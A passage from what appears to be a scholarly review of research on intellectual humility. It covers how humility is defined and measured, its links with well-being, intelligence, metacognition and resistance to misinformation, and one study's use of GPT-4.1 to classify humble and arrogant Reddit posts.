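The three disputed features should be considered separately. Respect for others seems best left out of the definition. Baehr agrees with Leary on this and regards it as a separate virtue, even though he rejects a purely cognitive definition. Lack of defensiveness has a stronger case for inclusion, because someone who gets angry whenever a colleague finds a mistake has not come to terms with being fallible. Openness to changing one's mind is the hardest to decide. Whitcomb and colleagues distinguish open-mindedness from humility, but someone who would never revise her beliefs does not seem to have accepted that she may be wrong.

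Leary's scale is broader than his definition. One of its six statements is "I recognize the value in opinions that are different from my own", and another is about enjoying information that conflicts with one's views. Researchers who want to know whether these features go together would do better to measure them separately and report each score.

### Humility and mental health

A single score for intellectual humility can hide differences in how its parts relate to mental health. Michael Prinzing and four colleagues tested two parts separately in *Metacognitive and Interpersonal Intellectual Humility Are Asymmetrically Associated with Well-Being* (2026). Metacognitive humility is appreciating the limits of one's own knowledge and abilities, and interpersonal humility is appreciating other people's knowledge and abilities. The researchers separated them because the reasons for expecting humility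 to be good for people mostly concerned their attitude to others, since those who respect other people's ideas should get on better with them. The reasons for expecting harm concerned people's attitude to themselves, because doubting one's beliefs can be unsettling.

*Two forms of intellectual humility have opposite links to mental health* (Dolan, 2026) found that, among 400 American adults, those with more interpersonal humility were happier, found their lives more meaningful, and were less depressed and anxious. For those with more metacognitive humility, the opposite was true on all four measures. An earlier analysis of 596 students and 527 other adults also linked interpersonal humility to less depression and anxiety, but found no such link for metacognitive humility.

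The researchers then used four surveys of 2,526 students at 14 American colleges over two years. The differences between students followed the same pattern. The researchers also compared each student with herself over time. When a student's interpersonal humility rose above its usual level, her sense of meaning tended to rise and her depression to fall. When her metacognitive humility was higher than usual for her, she tended to be more depressed and anxious.

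Comparing students with themselves rules out explanations based on fixed differences between people, such as their upbringing, but it doesn't show what causes what. Prinzing and his colleagues accept that poor mental health might make people dwell on their intellectual flaws. They find it harder to see why happiness would make people respect others more and question their own beliefs less. But happy people may well think better of everybody, including themselves.

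The statements may also fail to separate humility from insecurity. One statement for metacognitive humility, also used in the General scale, is "I question my own opinions, positions, and viewpoints because they could be wrong". A careful scientist would agree with it, and so would a depressed student who thinks she is stupid. Church suspected that servile people distort research on humility and mental health in this way. If only people with very high scores were servile, those with moderate scores should have had better mental health than those at either extreme, but the researchers tested for such a curve in the adult study and found none. The test can't rule out a mixture of humble and insecure people at every level of the scale.

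For the same reason, the study doesn't refute Whitcomb and colleagues' prediction that humble people feel less anxious about their limitations. The prediction is about people who have accepted their limitations, and a person can constantly question her opinions without accepting her limitations.

Prinzing concludes that encouraging respect for other people's ideas may be more effective and ethically simpler than encouraging self-doubt. Recognising one's fallibility could still be a virtue even if it makes people unhappy, since intellectual virtues are supposed to help people find the truth, and other virtues, such as courage, aren't always pleasant either.

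Humility about oneself could also have benefits. Chukwudebe, Manalili and colleagues (2025) argue that intellectual humility could go with greater well-being, as general humility does, because humble people are more open to criticism and feel less threatened by it. This is compatible with Prinzing's results, because not feeling threatened is different from doubting oneself. One part of the Comprehensive scale measures not feeling threatened, but people score high on it by denying statements such as "When someone contradicts my most important beliefs, it feels like a personal attack". Someone who can honestly deny that is already fairly secure, so if high scorers were happier, the choice of statements might partly explain it.

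## Whether people can report their own humility, and the alternatives

In 2006 a newspaper quoted Archbishop Peter Akinola as saying, "Many people say I embarrass them with my humility." Meagher, Latendresse and Rowatt (2015), in *Contrasting self-report and consensus ratings of intellectual humility and arrogance*, use the remark to introduce a common objection to humility questionnaires, which is that the highest scorers may not be the humblest people. The objection runs as follows:

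- To rate their own humility correctly, people need insight into their limitations and how they handle them.
- Arrogant people lack this insight, so they rate themselves as humbler than they are.
- Humble people notice their own failings and dislike boasting, so they rate themselves as less humble than they are.

Rudnev, Rodriguez de la Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring intellectual humility through situated behavior*, call this the humility paradox. Each premise has exceptions. An arrogant person needs no special insight to agree with "I like to be the smartest person in the room", because they may see nothing wrong with it. Some arrogant people also know their limitations well, such as a pundit who bluffs about current affairs. And humble people will give themselves lower scores only if humility involves underrating oneself, which Whitcomb and colleagues deny.

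Errors of this kind can still leave people in the right order. Suppose a perfect test would give Carl 3 out of 10 for humility and Dina 8. If Carl rates himself three points too high and Dina rates herself one point too low, they score 6 and 7, and the questionnaire still ranks them correctly. It would rank them wrongly only if Carl's overrating and Dina's underrating added up to more than five points. So the objection has a mild form, that the scores are less accurate than they look, and a strong form, that the ranking is reversed.

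### Testing the objection

Meagher and colleagues had 103 psychology students who had worked in teams for a semester rate themselves and their teammates on humility and other qualities, such as competence. They then measured self-enhancement, which is rating oneself higher on a quality than one's other ratings would predict. Where possible, the researchers adjusted for how students rated their teammates and how their teammates rated them, because a student who calls herself funny isn't flattering herself if she finds everybody funny or everybody finds her funny.

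Students who rated themselves as humble tended to overrate their competence (*r* = .42), leadership (.38), openness to experience (.31) and sense of humour (.22). Meagher and colleagues remark that there is little reason to think humble people are funnier than their teammates realise. Students whose teammates rated them as humble did not tend to overrate themselves.

This is good evidence that a favourable view of oneself raises humility scores. The comparison with teammates' ratings is a little unfair, however, because someone who rates herself generously on everything will raise both her humility and self-enhancement scores, but her habit doesn't affect her teammates' ratings. The humility scale also had only four statements, all flattering, including "Is intellectually humble". Other researchers have avoided that wording, so better questionnaires may have less of this problem.

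The same students' ratings of their own arrogance correlated at .39 with their teammates' ratings, after allowing for measurement error. The correlation for humility was only .21 and was not statistically significant. Arrogant people therefore seem to have some idea that they are arrogant, or at least that they think their ideas are better than other people's.

Earlier research on general humility found mixed results. In one study, people rated one another after spending about three hours together, and those whom others rated as more humble tended to rate themselves as less humble (*r* = −.31), as the strong form of the objection predicts. But another study of honesty and humility found positive correlations between self-ratings and other people's ratings, from .22 for casual acquaintances to .60 for romantic partners.

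Bowes (2019), in *Expanding the Nomological Network of Intellectual Humility*, asked 573 adults to estimate their scores on an intelligence test and a trivia quiz. Bowes was looking for something like the Dunning-Kruger effect, with the least humble people overestimating themselves most. If arrogant people got the highest humility scores, the people with those scores should have overestimated themselves.

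On the Comprehensive scale, the lowest-scoring quarter overestimated their results on the intelligence test, and everyone else underestimated theirs on the trivia quiz. Neither result was significant on the other test, and Leary's General scale showed no significant differences. Bowes concluded there was little consistent evidence of the effect. This comparison is indirect because it grouped people by their own ratings, so it couldn't identify anyone who was arrogant but claimed to be humble. Still, the significant differences went against the strong form of the objection.

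Another of Bowes's results favours the objection. On all five humility scales in the study, people with high scores thought they were less prone to bias than the average American. They may have been right, but we would also expect an arrogant person who filled in the questionnaire sincerely to think this.

The mild form of the objection therefore seems correct. Humility scores partly reflect how favourably people see themselves, and agree only weakly with how others see them. The evidence for the strong form is one negative correlation among people who had just met. An employer can learn very little about a particular applicant from a high score, but researchers can still learn something by comparing large groups of high and low scorers.

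### Asking other people

Other people can rate someone's humility without flattering themselves, but their ratings are of little use unless the raters agree. Meagher and colleagues first tested whether they do with 120 students who had never met. In groups of three to five, the students each described a strength and a weakness, listed what would change if everyone grew two extra thumbs, and worked on three exam problems together. After about 20 minutes, they all rated one another. Another 103 students, who had worked in teams all semester, did the same.

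Ratings can differ because some raters are generous to everybody, because a particular pair get on well, or because the people they are rating really do strike everyone differently. Only the last of these is agreement. The table gives its share of the variation in ratings:

| | After about 20 minutes | After a semester |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 2.5% | 10.5% |
| Arrogance | 0% | 26.1% |
| Extraversion | 27.1% | 43.8% |

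After 20 minutes the students agreed on who was outgoing but not on who was humble or arrogant. After a semester they agreed to some extent on all three. People probably agree more about humility when they know each other better, but the difference between the two studies was significant only for arrogance (for humility, *p* = .148). Even after a semester, more of the variation in humility ratings came from how generous the raters were (23.8%) than from the person they were rating.

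Teammates also had trouble telling humility from niceness. Their ratings of humility and agreeableness correlated at .98 after correcting for measurement error. They tended to think that the teammates they rated as humble had low self-esteem, and those teammates tended to describe themselves as not dominant. A student who gave way to everyone would probably have been rated as very humble.

Raters can also underestimate a person's humility. Musholt (2026) distinguishes humility as a state of mind from humility that people express, and points out that introversion or local customs may stop a child from showing humility she has. Raters see only the expressed kind. Their ratings avoid self-flattery, but they can't tell whether a quiet colleague is aware of her limitations or is just introverted.

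### Reports from daily life

Researchers can also ask people repeatedly about the past several hours instead of asking what they are usually like. Jayawickreme describes a three-week study in which 111 undergraduates used their phones twice a day to rate statements about the previous twelve hours, such as "I complimented the good ideas of those who disagreed with me".

The students reported more humility when they saw the other person as moral, and less when they found the situation disagreeable. Jayawickreme writes that these perceptions caused the changes, but the study can't establish that, because a student who is already in a humble mood may think better of whoever she is talking to. Jayawickreme found the results somewhat disappointing, because people seemed to manage humility when it was easy but struggle with it when it would have been most valuable.

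These reports rely less on memory than a general questionnaire does, and they let researchers see which situations bring humility out. The same statements also come in a version about what people are usually like, which allows a direct comparison, according to *Intellectual Humility as a Component of Wisdom*. But the method asks each person for up to 42 reports, and someone who misjudges his own behaviour could misjudge it in every one.

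### Coding what people say and write

Researchers can avoid self-ratings by coding people's words. For *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate*, linguists studied recordings of 303 people discussing university tuition fees. They gave credit for engaging with what others said ("okay but") and deducted it for exaggerated certainty ("obviously") and for a high proportion of bare agreement ("yeah"). This treats arrogance and servility as separate failings, which many questionnaires don't do. When additional coders coded the contributions of 81 participants, agreement between coders ranged from .88 to .99 across the categories, where 1 is perfect.

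Such high agreement shows that trained people can reliably identify the same features of speech, but not that those features express humility, since someone can say "okay but" often without being humble. The coded scores were unrelated to the speakers' questionnaire scores, and the researchers suggest that people perform in conversation. Someone who is sure she is open to other views may also see little need to show it.

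Written posts are harder to code. D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, had three people look for signs of humility and arrogance in posts about American politics on Reddit, a discussion site. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that coders would reach by chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

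If two coders agree on 80% of posts and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is .30/.50 = .60. The Reddit coders worked through the first 50 posts together and discussed their disagreements after each later round. Their average kappa reached .63 only after they dropped the labels that almost never applied. They then went through all the posts again and agreed on an answer for each.

The researchers used these joint answers to check how well a language model, GPT-4.1, sorted the posts into humble, arrogant and neutral. Its F1 score was .74, where 1 is perfect. For each category, this score combines the share of the model's labels that were correct with the share of that category's posts it found. The model mislabeled about 40% of the humble posts as neutral. Newer models may do better, but the human coders' disagreements suggest that some posts have no clear right answer.

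A machine can score far more posts than people can read, and averaging its scores across many posts by the same person cancels out some of its errors. But the scores still measure how humble the writing is, rather than how humble the writer is. D'Alonzo and colleagues also found in an experiment that an online tool could nudge people into writing humbler posts, though their characters are unlikely to have changed while they edited a comment.

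### Recalling three disagreements

Rudnev and colleagues wanted a measure that would also work for people with little schooling and no experience of questionnaires. They point out that ordinary humility statements are hard for anyone to answer. To say accurately how willing she is to change her mind, a respondent would have to remember every time she met contrary evidence, judge how she responded each time, and average the results. She is more likely to choose an answer that sounds appropriate.

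The researchers began with 30 interviews in rural Honduras. The villagers found it easier to talk about events from their own lives than about invented ones, and they struggled with numerical ratings. Some were uncomfortable discussing "disagreements", so the researchers asked about "differences in opinion" instead.

In the finished version, people recall three recent differences of opinion: one of their own choosing, one in which they were wrong and one in which they were right. They describe the circumstances of each, then answer yes or no to whether they did or thought each of six things. Four count towards humility, including listening carefully to the other person. The other two, thinking that their own opinion was worth more and trying to convince the other person, count against it. People who say yes to an item are then asked whether they did it somewhat or very much.

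The researchers tried this online with Hispanic Americans, 357 in English and 236 in Spanish, and face to face with 2,567 adults in 136 Honduran villages. The online numbers exclude about half of the original responses, which the researchers removed because they were meaningless and probably came from bots.

In all three samples, people reported more humility when they had been wrong than when they had been right, a difference that a measure of humility ought to detect. In Honduras, the difference appeared only after the researchers used the two reversed questions to adjust for people who say yes to everything.

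In the English-speaking sample, people's general level of humility across the three events correlated at .28 with the General scale and at −.01 with a measure of social desirability, the tendency to present oneself favourably. The yes-saying tendency that the researchers had removed correlated with social desirability at .18. This suggests that asking about particular events and adjusting for yes-saying removes much of the self-flattery from the scores.

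The method still depends on people's own accounts. A man who spent an argument waiting for his turn to speak may sincerely remember listening carefully. Arrogant people also find the second event particularly hard, because they can recall being wrong only if they noticed it at the time or later. The English-speaking participants had a reason to think of something, since they earned $10 for describing three events but only $5 for two. Rudnev and colleagues acknowledge that they still rely on self-report and suggest adding ratings from partners and observers.

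Their measure also covers only disagreements with other people. It correlated more strongly with considering different viewpoints (.53) than with recognising the limits of one's knowledge (.32), as measured by another questionnaire about the same event. The measure would probably miss the humility of the crystallographer in Snow's novel, who discovers his mistake while alone with a photograph.

Asking about real events revealed a pattern that a general questionnaire would have missed. Honduran men scored slightly higher on humility than women, but the women more often recalled disagreements with people of lower status, such as their children. People reported more humility towards someone of higher status, though this may be prudence rather than humility. Once the researchers allowed for status, the gap between men and women was no longer significant.

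### Whether humility is still a trait

Rudnev and colleagues also divided the variation in humility into differences between people and differences between the same person's three events:

| Sample | Variance within persons | Variance between persons | Correlations between events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, in English | 74% | 26% | .25 to .32 |
| Americans, in Spanish | 81% | 19% | .16 to .24 |
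| Honduran villagers | 56% | 44% | .23 to .30 |

Their summary gives the range of 74–81% for all the samples, but it holds only for the American ones. The Hondurans look more consistent, although the correlations between events were about the same for them as for the Americans. The undergraduates with the phones also varied more over time than they differed from one another.

Humility can still be a trait even if most of the variance in it lies within persons. Suppose Ruth scores 3, 5 and 7 for humility in three arguments and Sam scores 5, 7 and 9. About 73% of the variance in these six scores lies within persons, yet Sam is two points humbler than Ruth on average. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the trait as a distribution of momentary states. In this sense, Ruth and Sam each have a typical level of humility and a range around it.

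This variation makes a single event a poor guide to a person. If 26% of the variance lies between persons, the formula for Cronbach's alpha, with events in place of statements, gives a reliability of about .51 for the average of three events and .78 for ten, so three events are too few to measure one person well. Because of this low reliability, the correlation of .28 with the General scale understates how closely the two measures are related. If that scale's reliability is about .77, as it was in Germany, the correlation without measurement error would be roughly .45, which means the measures overlap but are far from interchangeable.

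The same figures limit how well any questionnaire could predict behaviour on one occasion. Even a perfect measure of the trait would correlate at only √.26, or about .51, with humility in a single event. This helps to explain why questionnaire scores didn't predict behaviour in the tuition-fee debate, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the correlations there were close to zero. Questionnaire scores stay fairly stable over several months, but part of that stability may come from how people see themselves rather than how they behave.

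These percentages could differ with another study method. The researchers deliberately asked for contrasting events, which may have increased the variation within each person. Misremembering one of the events would increase it too.

We would also expect a humble person's humility to vary somewhat across situations. On the limitations-owning account, people should attend to their limitations when the situation calls for it, so a person who is humbler when she is wrong than when she is right is behaving as she should. Someone who deferred equally to everyone about everything would be consistent but servile. Humility can also vary for bad reasons, as when a woman listens to her employer but ignores her daughter. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to record how much humility each situation called for as well as how much the person showed.

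## Whether humility goes with intelligence and self-knowledge

Several groups of researchers have studied whether people with high humility scores are more intelligent and better at judging what they know. Their findings conflict, partly because they used different questionnaires and because "intelligence" can mean several things.

### What "part of intelligence" could mean

Psychologists usually count a skill as part of intelligence if people who are good at it also tend to do well on other mental tests. For example, people who are good at defining words also tend to be good at completing patterns, though the two tasks seem to have little in common. Humility might meet this standard. In 2015 Peter Samuelson and Ian Church proposed that relying on quick intuition can make people arrogant, and that humility requires slow, deliberate thinking. If so, people who are good at deliberate thinking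 should find humility easier and also do better on intelligence tests.

On this view, humility should correlate substantially with ability tests. In Bowes's study, the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three problems like the bat-and-ball problem, correlated at .51 with a 16-question intelligence test. If humility questionnaires correlated with such tests at only .10, it would be hard to argue that the tests measure humility.

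Zmigrod (2019), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Ideological Thinking*, objects that people can think slowly and deliberately and still cling to an old idea. A clever lawyer might spend a weekend finding reasons why his first opinion was right. He has ability but uses it badly, which suggests that humility could be a thinking disposition, a habit that governs how people use their ability. The psychologist Jonathan Baron argued in the 1980s that intelligence includes dispositions such as looking for evidence against one's favourite answer. Keith Stanovich agrees that such dispositions matter and that ordinary tests miss them, because the tests measure how well people think when given a problem and told to try hard. But he would use "intelligence" only for what the tests measure and treat the dispositions as part of rationality.

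Baron and Stanovich therefore disagree mostly about what the word "intelligence" should cover. Both would expect people with good thinking dispositions to think better than other people of the same ability. If humble people's advantage disappeared once researchers controlled for ability, humility would not be a useful disposition in this sense.

Humility could also be part of wisdom. Igor Grossmann and other psychologists who study wise reasoning group it with considering other people's perspectives, recognising that circumstances may change, and looking for compromise. The argument is that many of life's hard problems, such as whether to confront a brother about his drinking, have no answer that a test could mark as right, and that handling them well requires recognising how much one can't know. It would count against this view if humble people were no better than others at seeing another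 person's side, but not if humility were uncorrelated with intelligence test scores, since clever people can be unwise.

### Ability, knowledge and grades

Krumrei-Mancuso, Haggard and colleagues (2019), in *Links between intellectual humility and acquiring knowledge*, reported five studies with 1,189 people in total. Intellectually humbler people had more general knowledge but slightly lower grades, and humility was unrelated to cognitive ability. According to PsyPost's *Intellectually humble people tend to possess more knowledge, study finds* (2019), Krumrei-Mancuso interprets this as a link between humility and crystallised, but not fluid, intelligence.

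A thinking disposition could produce this pattern. Someone who notices gaps in her knowledge and enjoys filling them will know more after twenty years of reading, but the reading won't make her much better at finding the next shape in a sequence. Krumrei-Mancuso and colleagues also found that humbler people were more curious, enjoyed thinking more and were keener to learn for its own sake, which may be how they came to know more. However, Jarrett points out that nobody has followed people over time to see whether humility or knowledge comes first. Reading could also make people humbler, for example by showing them how much historians disagree about the French Revolution.

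The lower grades are unexpected, because students who learn more should get better grades, but this result came from a different group and questionnaire than the link with general knowledge. That link appeared among 604 adults who took the 22-statement Comprehensive scale online, and the lower grades among college students who took a shorter questionnaire. On the shorter one, agreeing with statements such as "I know just about everything there is to know" lowers the score.

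Jarrett suggests that successful students may treat their grades as proof of their ability and may have had little chance to discover its limits. If so, good grades would lower students' humility scores, and humility need not have harmed anyone's grades. A questionnaire that takes points off for saying you know a lot could also penalise accurate self-knowledge, since a student with top marks who says this may be right.

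### Intelligence or flexibility

Zmigrod found that intellectually humbler people tended to have higher fluid intelligence. In the study, also published as *The psychological roots of intellectual humility*, 108 online participants took the Comprehensive scale and solved nine pattern puzzles. They also took two tests of cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between ways of thinking. In one, they had 90 seconds each to list uses for a brick and for a newspaper. In the other, they listed red things and things on wheels. Their flexibility score was the number of different categories their answers fell into, so someone who suggested using the brick to build a wall, a house and a garage would score lower than someone who suggested a wall, a doorstop and a weapon.

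Humility was related to both intelligence and flexibility, and somewhat more strongly to flexibility. The two also interacted, meaning that the effect of one depended on the level of the other. In Zmigrod's statistical model, a person's expected humility score differs from that of someone average on both by

0.96 *I* + 2.92 *F* − 1.39 *I* × *F*,

where *I* and *F* are the person's distances from the average intelligence and flexibility scores. The table applies this formula to people one standard deviation below or above average:

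| | Low flexibility | High flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Low intelligence | −8.9 | +4.3 |
| High intelligence | +2.7 | +1.9 |

The Comprehensive scale runs from 22 to 110, so these differences are moderate. People low on both intelligence and flexibility are the least humble, and the other three groups are fairly similar. Zmigrod concludes that either trait is enough for high humility and that having both adds nothing.

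A sample of 108 people is too small to establish this idea. If intelligence and flexibility were unrelated, only about three of them would be that low on both, so the −8.9 depends heavily on the model being right. The link between intelligence and humility is also uncertain. Before Zmigrod added the interaction, the 95% confidence interval for the increase in humility associated with each extra puzzle solved ran from almost zero to about two points.

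Only two of the scale's four parts, openness to revising one's views and respect for other people's views, were related to intelligence and flexibility. People who solved more puzzles were no less likely to think their own ideas better than everyone else's, or to feel threatened by disagreement. The total score's alpha was only .66 in this sample, although the alphas of the four parts ranged from .82 to .93. For a scale with 22 statements, .66 is low enough to suggest that the parts were only weakly related to one another.

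These results are easier to reconcile with those of Krumrei-Mancuso and colleagues if the true correlation with ability is small. A study of 200 people would fail to detect a correlation of .10 about 70% of the time. Small studies that do detect one tend to overestimate it, because only a large correlation reaches statistical significance in a small sample.

Bowes provides a better test, with 573 people and five humility questionnaires. Four of the five correlated weakly to moderately with the intelligence test. The exception was a questionnaire by Tenelle Porter and Karina Schumann that includes statements about admiring other people's intellect. Verbal reasoning, which draws partly on vocabulary, was related to all five questionnaires, but mentally rotating three-dimensional objects was related to only two. This fits Krumrei-Mancuso's view that humility has more to do with knowledge than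 with solving new problems, although the correlations with pattern puzzles weren't zero.

Children may differ from adults in which parts of humility go with intelligence. Zmigrod describes a 2017 study by Judith Danovitch and colleagues in which more intelligent six- to eight-year-olds were better at acknowledging the limits of their own knowledge, but not at the social side of humility, such as being receptive to other people's ideas. This only partly matches the adult results, because respect for other people's views was one of the two parts that went with intelligence in adults, though Zmigrod regards the findings as matching.

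### Remembering what one has read

People who know their limits should be able to tell what they have come across from what they haven't. In *Knowing what you know*, Deffler, Leary and Hoyle (2016) tested this with 155 adults who had taken Leary's six-statement General scale. Participants read 40 statements for and against same-sex marriage, drones, legal marijuana and a common school curriculum. They then rated how familiar they were with 64 names and terms, 24 of them invented. Finally, they took a surprise memory test, picking out the 40 statements they had read from a list that also included 20 new ones.

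Humbler people did better on the memory test, whether or not they agreed with the statements. The difference was equivalent to a correlation of about .19. They were no more inclined than others to call a statement new. They spent longer reading the statements they disagreed with, but this didn't explain their better memory.

A good score on this test is mainly evidence of a good memory, not of knowing how good one's memory is. Participants' confidence ratings for each answer are better evidence of self-knowledge. Humbler people were less confident when they were wrong, but just as confident when they were right. We would expect this from better self-knowledge, because a person who doubted everything would also be less sure of her right answers. The difference was small, about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale for each standard deviation of humility. Better memory could also explain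 part of it, since metacognitive sensitivity tends to rise with skill.

### Claims to know things that don't exist

In the same study, humbler people were better at telling real names and terms from invented ones, with a correlation of about .24. The correlation fell to about .17 when Deffler and colleagues controlled for education, which they used as a rough stand-in for general knowledge. The least humble people showed no tendency to claim familiarity with nearly everything, though the researchers had expected them to.

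*Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility* reports a larger test with 980 people. The correlations differed between the four parts of the scale:

| Part of the scale | Telling real items from invented ones | Readiness to claim familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | .27 | −.16 |
| Intellectual modesty | −.01 | −.09 |
| Corrigibility | −.05 | −.04 |
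| Engagement | .17 | .01 |

Open-minded people were better at spotting the invented items and a little more cautious in general. The link with caution remained when the researchers controlled for six broad personality traits. The result for modesty was more surprising, because people who like to be the smartest person in the room were hardly more inclined than anyone else to claim knowledge they lacked, despite having an obvious motive.

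Krumrei-Mancuso and colleagues also found that humbler people claimed less knowledge of things that don't exist. In Bowes's study, people with high scores on any of the five questionnaires were better at telling real items from fakes. High scorers on the Comprehensive scale, Alfano's scale and Stacey McElroy and colleagues' scale were also more cautious, but high scorers on Leary's General scale and Porter and Schumann's scale were not.

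The finding that surprised Deffler and colleagues may have come from their choice of scale. People who say yes to everything will claim to have heard of the invented "Mississippi Purchase" and will also score high on the General scale, which has no reversed statements. This could hide a tendency for humble people to be more cautious. Yes-saying should roughly cancel out on the Comprehensive scale and on Alfano's open-mindedness part, where half the statements are reversed. High scorers on both were more cautious.

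The results for accuracy are more consistent, but accuracy does not measure only self-knowledge, because someone who knows a lot of history can recognise that "Hamrick's Rebellion" is wrong. Controlling for education only roughly corrects for this, because two people with the same degree can know very different amounts.

### Estimating one's own ability

Krumrei-Mancuso and colleagues found that humbler people tended to underestimate how well they had done on a test of cognitive ability. Humbler people also claimed to know fewer invented items, which seems accurate, so the researchers describe their findings on self-knowledge as mixed. The two findings fit together if humble people rate themselves lower on everything, because they would then make fewer false claims of knowledge and also underestimate their scores.

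The underestimation counts slightly against the prediction by Whitcomb and colleagues that humble people would estimate their strengths accurately. It fits Julia Driver's view that modesty involves underrating oneself. But a questionnaire may give high scores to servile people as well as humble ones, and servile people would underestimate themselves whichever view is right.

In two further studies, researchers tested whether humility protects people from the Dunning-Kruger effect. In the first, people filled in a humility questionnaire and predicted how they would rank on a test of fluid intelligence before taking it. Those who did badly tended to overestimate their rank, especially if they were less humble. The second study had the same results with a general-knowledge test and additional humility questionnaires. Humility was unrelated to people's test scores, which counts against the link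 between humility and general knowledge that Krumrei-Mancuso and colleagues found.

These results could arise even if humble people had no insight into their ability. Suppose every humble person predicts they will beat 50% of people, every arrogant person predicts 70%, and both groups do equally well on the test. People in the bottom quarter beat 12.5% on average, so the humble ones overrate themselves by 37.5 percentage points and the arrogant ones by 57.5. People in the top quarter beat 87.5% on average, so the humble ones underrate themselves by 37.5 points and the arrogant ones by 17.5. The arrogant people are less accurate in the bottom quarter and more accurate in the top quarter, although nobody in either group has any idea how they will do. To find evidence of insight, researchers would have to show that humble people's predictions rise more steeply with their results than arrogant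 people's do.

Bowes's results for overconfidence were also inconsistent. People who scored high on the Comprehensive, Alfano or McElroy scale were slightly less likely to exaggerate how they compared with others. Scores on Porter and Schumann's scale were not related to any kind of overconfidence. High scorers on Leary's General scale, who say they accept that they may be wrong, overestimated their results on the intelligence test slightly more than low scorers.

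### Confidence that follows accuracy

The clearest evidence on self-knowledge comes from *Intellectual Humility Links to Metacognitive Ability*, which separated accuracy, overall confidence and metacognitive sensitivity. Earlier research on humility had often mixed these together. In a survey, 999 Americans read summaries of fictitious studies about renewable energy, so nobody could have read about the results beforehand. After each summary, they chose between two interpretations of the evidence and rated their confidence.

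Humbler people chose the correct interpretation more often. Their confidence also better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones, even after controlling for their greater accuracy. They weren't less confident overall. They differed from less humble people roughly as Leo differs from Grace, who is as confident as he is on average but can't tell which of her answers to withhold.

This study addresses two weaknesses of the earlier ones. Better memory or knowledge can't easily explain the result, because the researchers controlled for accuracy. A general tendency to rate oneself low can't either, since it would have reduced overall confidence. The finding also supports that of Deffler and colleagues, whose humbler participants were less sure only of their wrong answers. But it comes from one survey on one divisive subject. Someone who is humble about climate policy might be bad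 at judging her own knowledge of medicine, and a person's politics could affect both her humility and how carefully she reads about wind farms.

Humble people could therefore have reasonable insight into particular answers while underestimating their total scores. A student may know that she is surer of question 3 than of question 7 and still guess too low a score for the whole exam. A habit of marking herself down can lower her estimate of her score without changing how she compares one answer with another.

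### Ability, disposition or wisdom

The evidence is weakest for the view that ability tests measure humility. Humility scores correlate at most modestly with these tests, some studies find no correlation, and in Zmigrod's data the part of the humility scale about overconfidence was unrelated to intelligence. The case for counting metacognitive sensitivity as an ability is better, since researchers can score it from people's answers rather than their self-descriptions. But people can have this ability without being humble, so showing that it is part of intelligence would not show that humility is too.

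Humility fits better as a thinking disposition. In *Evidence-based scientific thinking and decision-making in everyday life*, a factor analysis grouped two parts of the Comprehensive scale, openness to revising one's views and lack of overconfidence, with a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking. People's humility also seems to depend on what they believe about intelligence. Zmigrod describes work by Porter and Schumann in which drawing people's attention to the idea that intelligence can grow made them humbler, whereas such a brief reminder would be unlikely to make anyone much better at pattern puzzles.

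Bowes tested whether humility predicts anything beyond what intelligence predicts. On average across the five questionnaires, after allowing for intelligence scores, humility still explained 21% of the differences in how much people said they enjoyed thinking and 21% of the differences in how far they said they relied on evidence (correlations of about .46). It explained about 1% of the differences in Cognitive Reflection Test scores (a correlation of .10), and three of the five questionnaires no longer predicted those scores.

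The difference matters because the Cognitive Reflection Test was the only one of these measures with right answers. Humble people describe themselves as careful, curious thinkers, whatever their intelligence, but they scored barely higher on this test than equally intelligent people who were less humble. The test has only three problems, so this result is not enough to reject the disposition view. It is a reason to distrust the larger figures, which only compare one self-description with another.

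None of these studies was designed to test whether humility is part of wisdom. The best support is the link Rudnev and colleagues found between humility and considering different viewpoints. But their measure of humility is partly about listening to opponents, so some of that link comes from overlap between the two measures. Researchers could test the idea more fairly by measuring humility only as awareness of one's own limits and having other people judge how well each person handles a family quarrel.

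## Whether humble people reason better

Clever people can still reason badly about vaccines or elections, so researchers also judge reasoning by its results. People who reason well should be able to tell strong arguments from weak ones and true claims from false ones, give up beliefs that turn out to be wrong, and forecast events accurately. Researchers have compared humility with all of these skills except forecasting, for which they have mostly measured actively open-minded thinking instead.

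### Strong and weak arguments

In 2017 Mark Leary and colleagues, who wrote the General scale, tested whether humbler people pay more attention to the quality of an argument. Nearly 400 people read a short essay in favour of dental flossing. The researchers randomly gave some a version with scientific evidence and the views of dental experts, and others a version with anecdotes from ordinary people. Participants then rated how strong, convincing and scientific the evidence was, for a total score between 3 and 27.

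The researchers expected humility to matter mainly for people who seldom flossed, since regular flossers had nothing to reconsider, and the results fitted this. Among people who seldom flossed, those with high humility scores rated the strong essay 4.4 points above the weak one. Those with low scores rated it only 1.3 points higher, a difference that could have been due to chance. Regular flossers preferred the strong essay regardless of their humility scores.

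Participants also rated eight reasons for flossing, which ranged from preventing gum disease to strengthening the fingers. Humbler people distinguished good reasons from poor ones more sharply, though the difference was equivalent to a correlation of only about .13. They had no stronger intention to floss in the following week.

This evidence is useful because the researchers controlled the quality of the essay and didn't rely on people's descriptions of their own thinking. But the main result depends on the combination of humility, flossing habits and type of essay, and results of that kind are often hard to repeat. The researchers also didn't measure intelligence, which could help people judge an essay and, to a small extent, score high on humility.

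Politics is a harder test than floss because people have stronger feelings about it and are prone to myside bias, the tendency to bolster their own views and dismiss evidence against them. Dolan (2022), in *Greater intellectual humility is associated with reduced political myside bias*, describes research by Shauna Bowes in which humbler people showed less of this bias.

### Belief in misinformation

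Most research on humility and reasoning concerns misinformation. Bowes and Fazio combined 469 correlations from 27 papers, with 33,814 participants in total. The papers covered conspiracy theories, fake news and pseudoscience (claims that look scientific but lack scientific support). The last column of the table gives the range that should contain the true correlation in about 90% of new studies of the same kind.

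| What the studies measured | Average correlation with humility | Likely range in new studies |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief in misinformation** | −.15 | −.41 to .11 |
| Conspiracy theories | −.11 | −.36 to .13 |
| Fake news | −.12 | −.29 to .06 |
| Pseudoscience | −.20 | −.48 to .08 |
| **Intentions** | .13 | −.07 to .33 |
| To investigate a claim | .29 | .02 to .56 |
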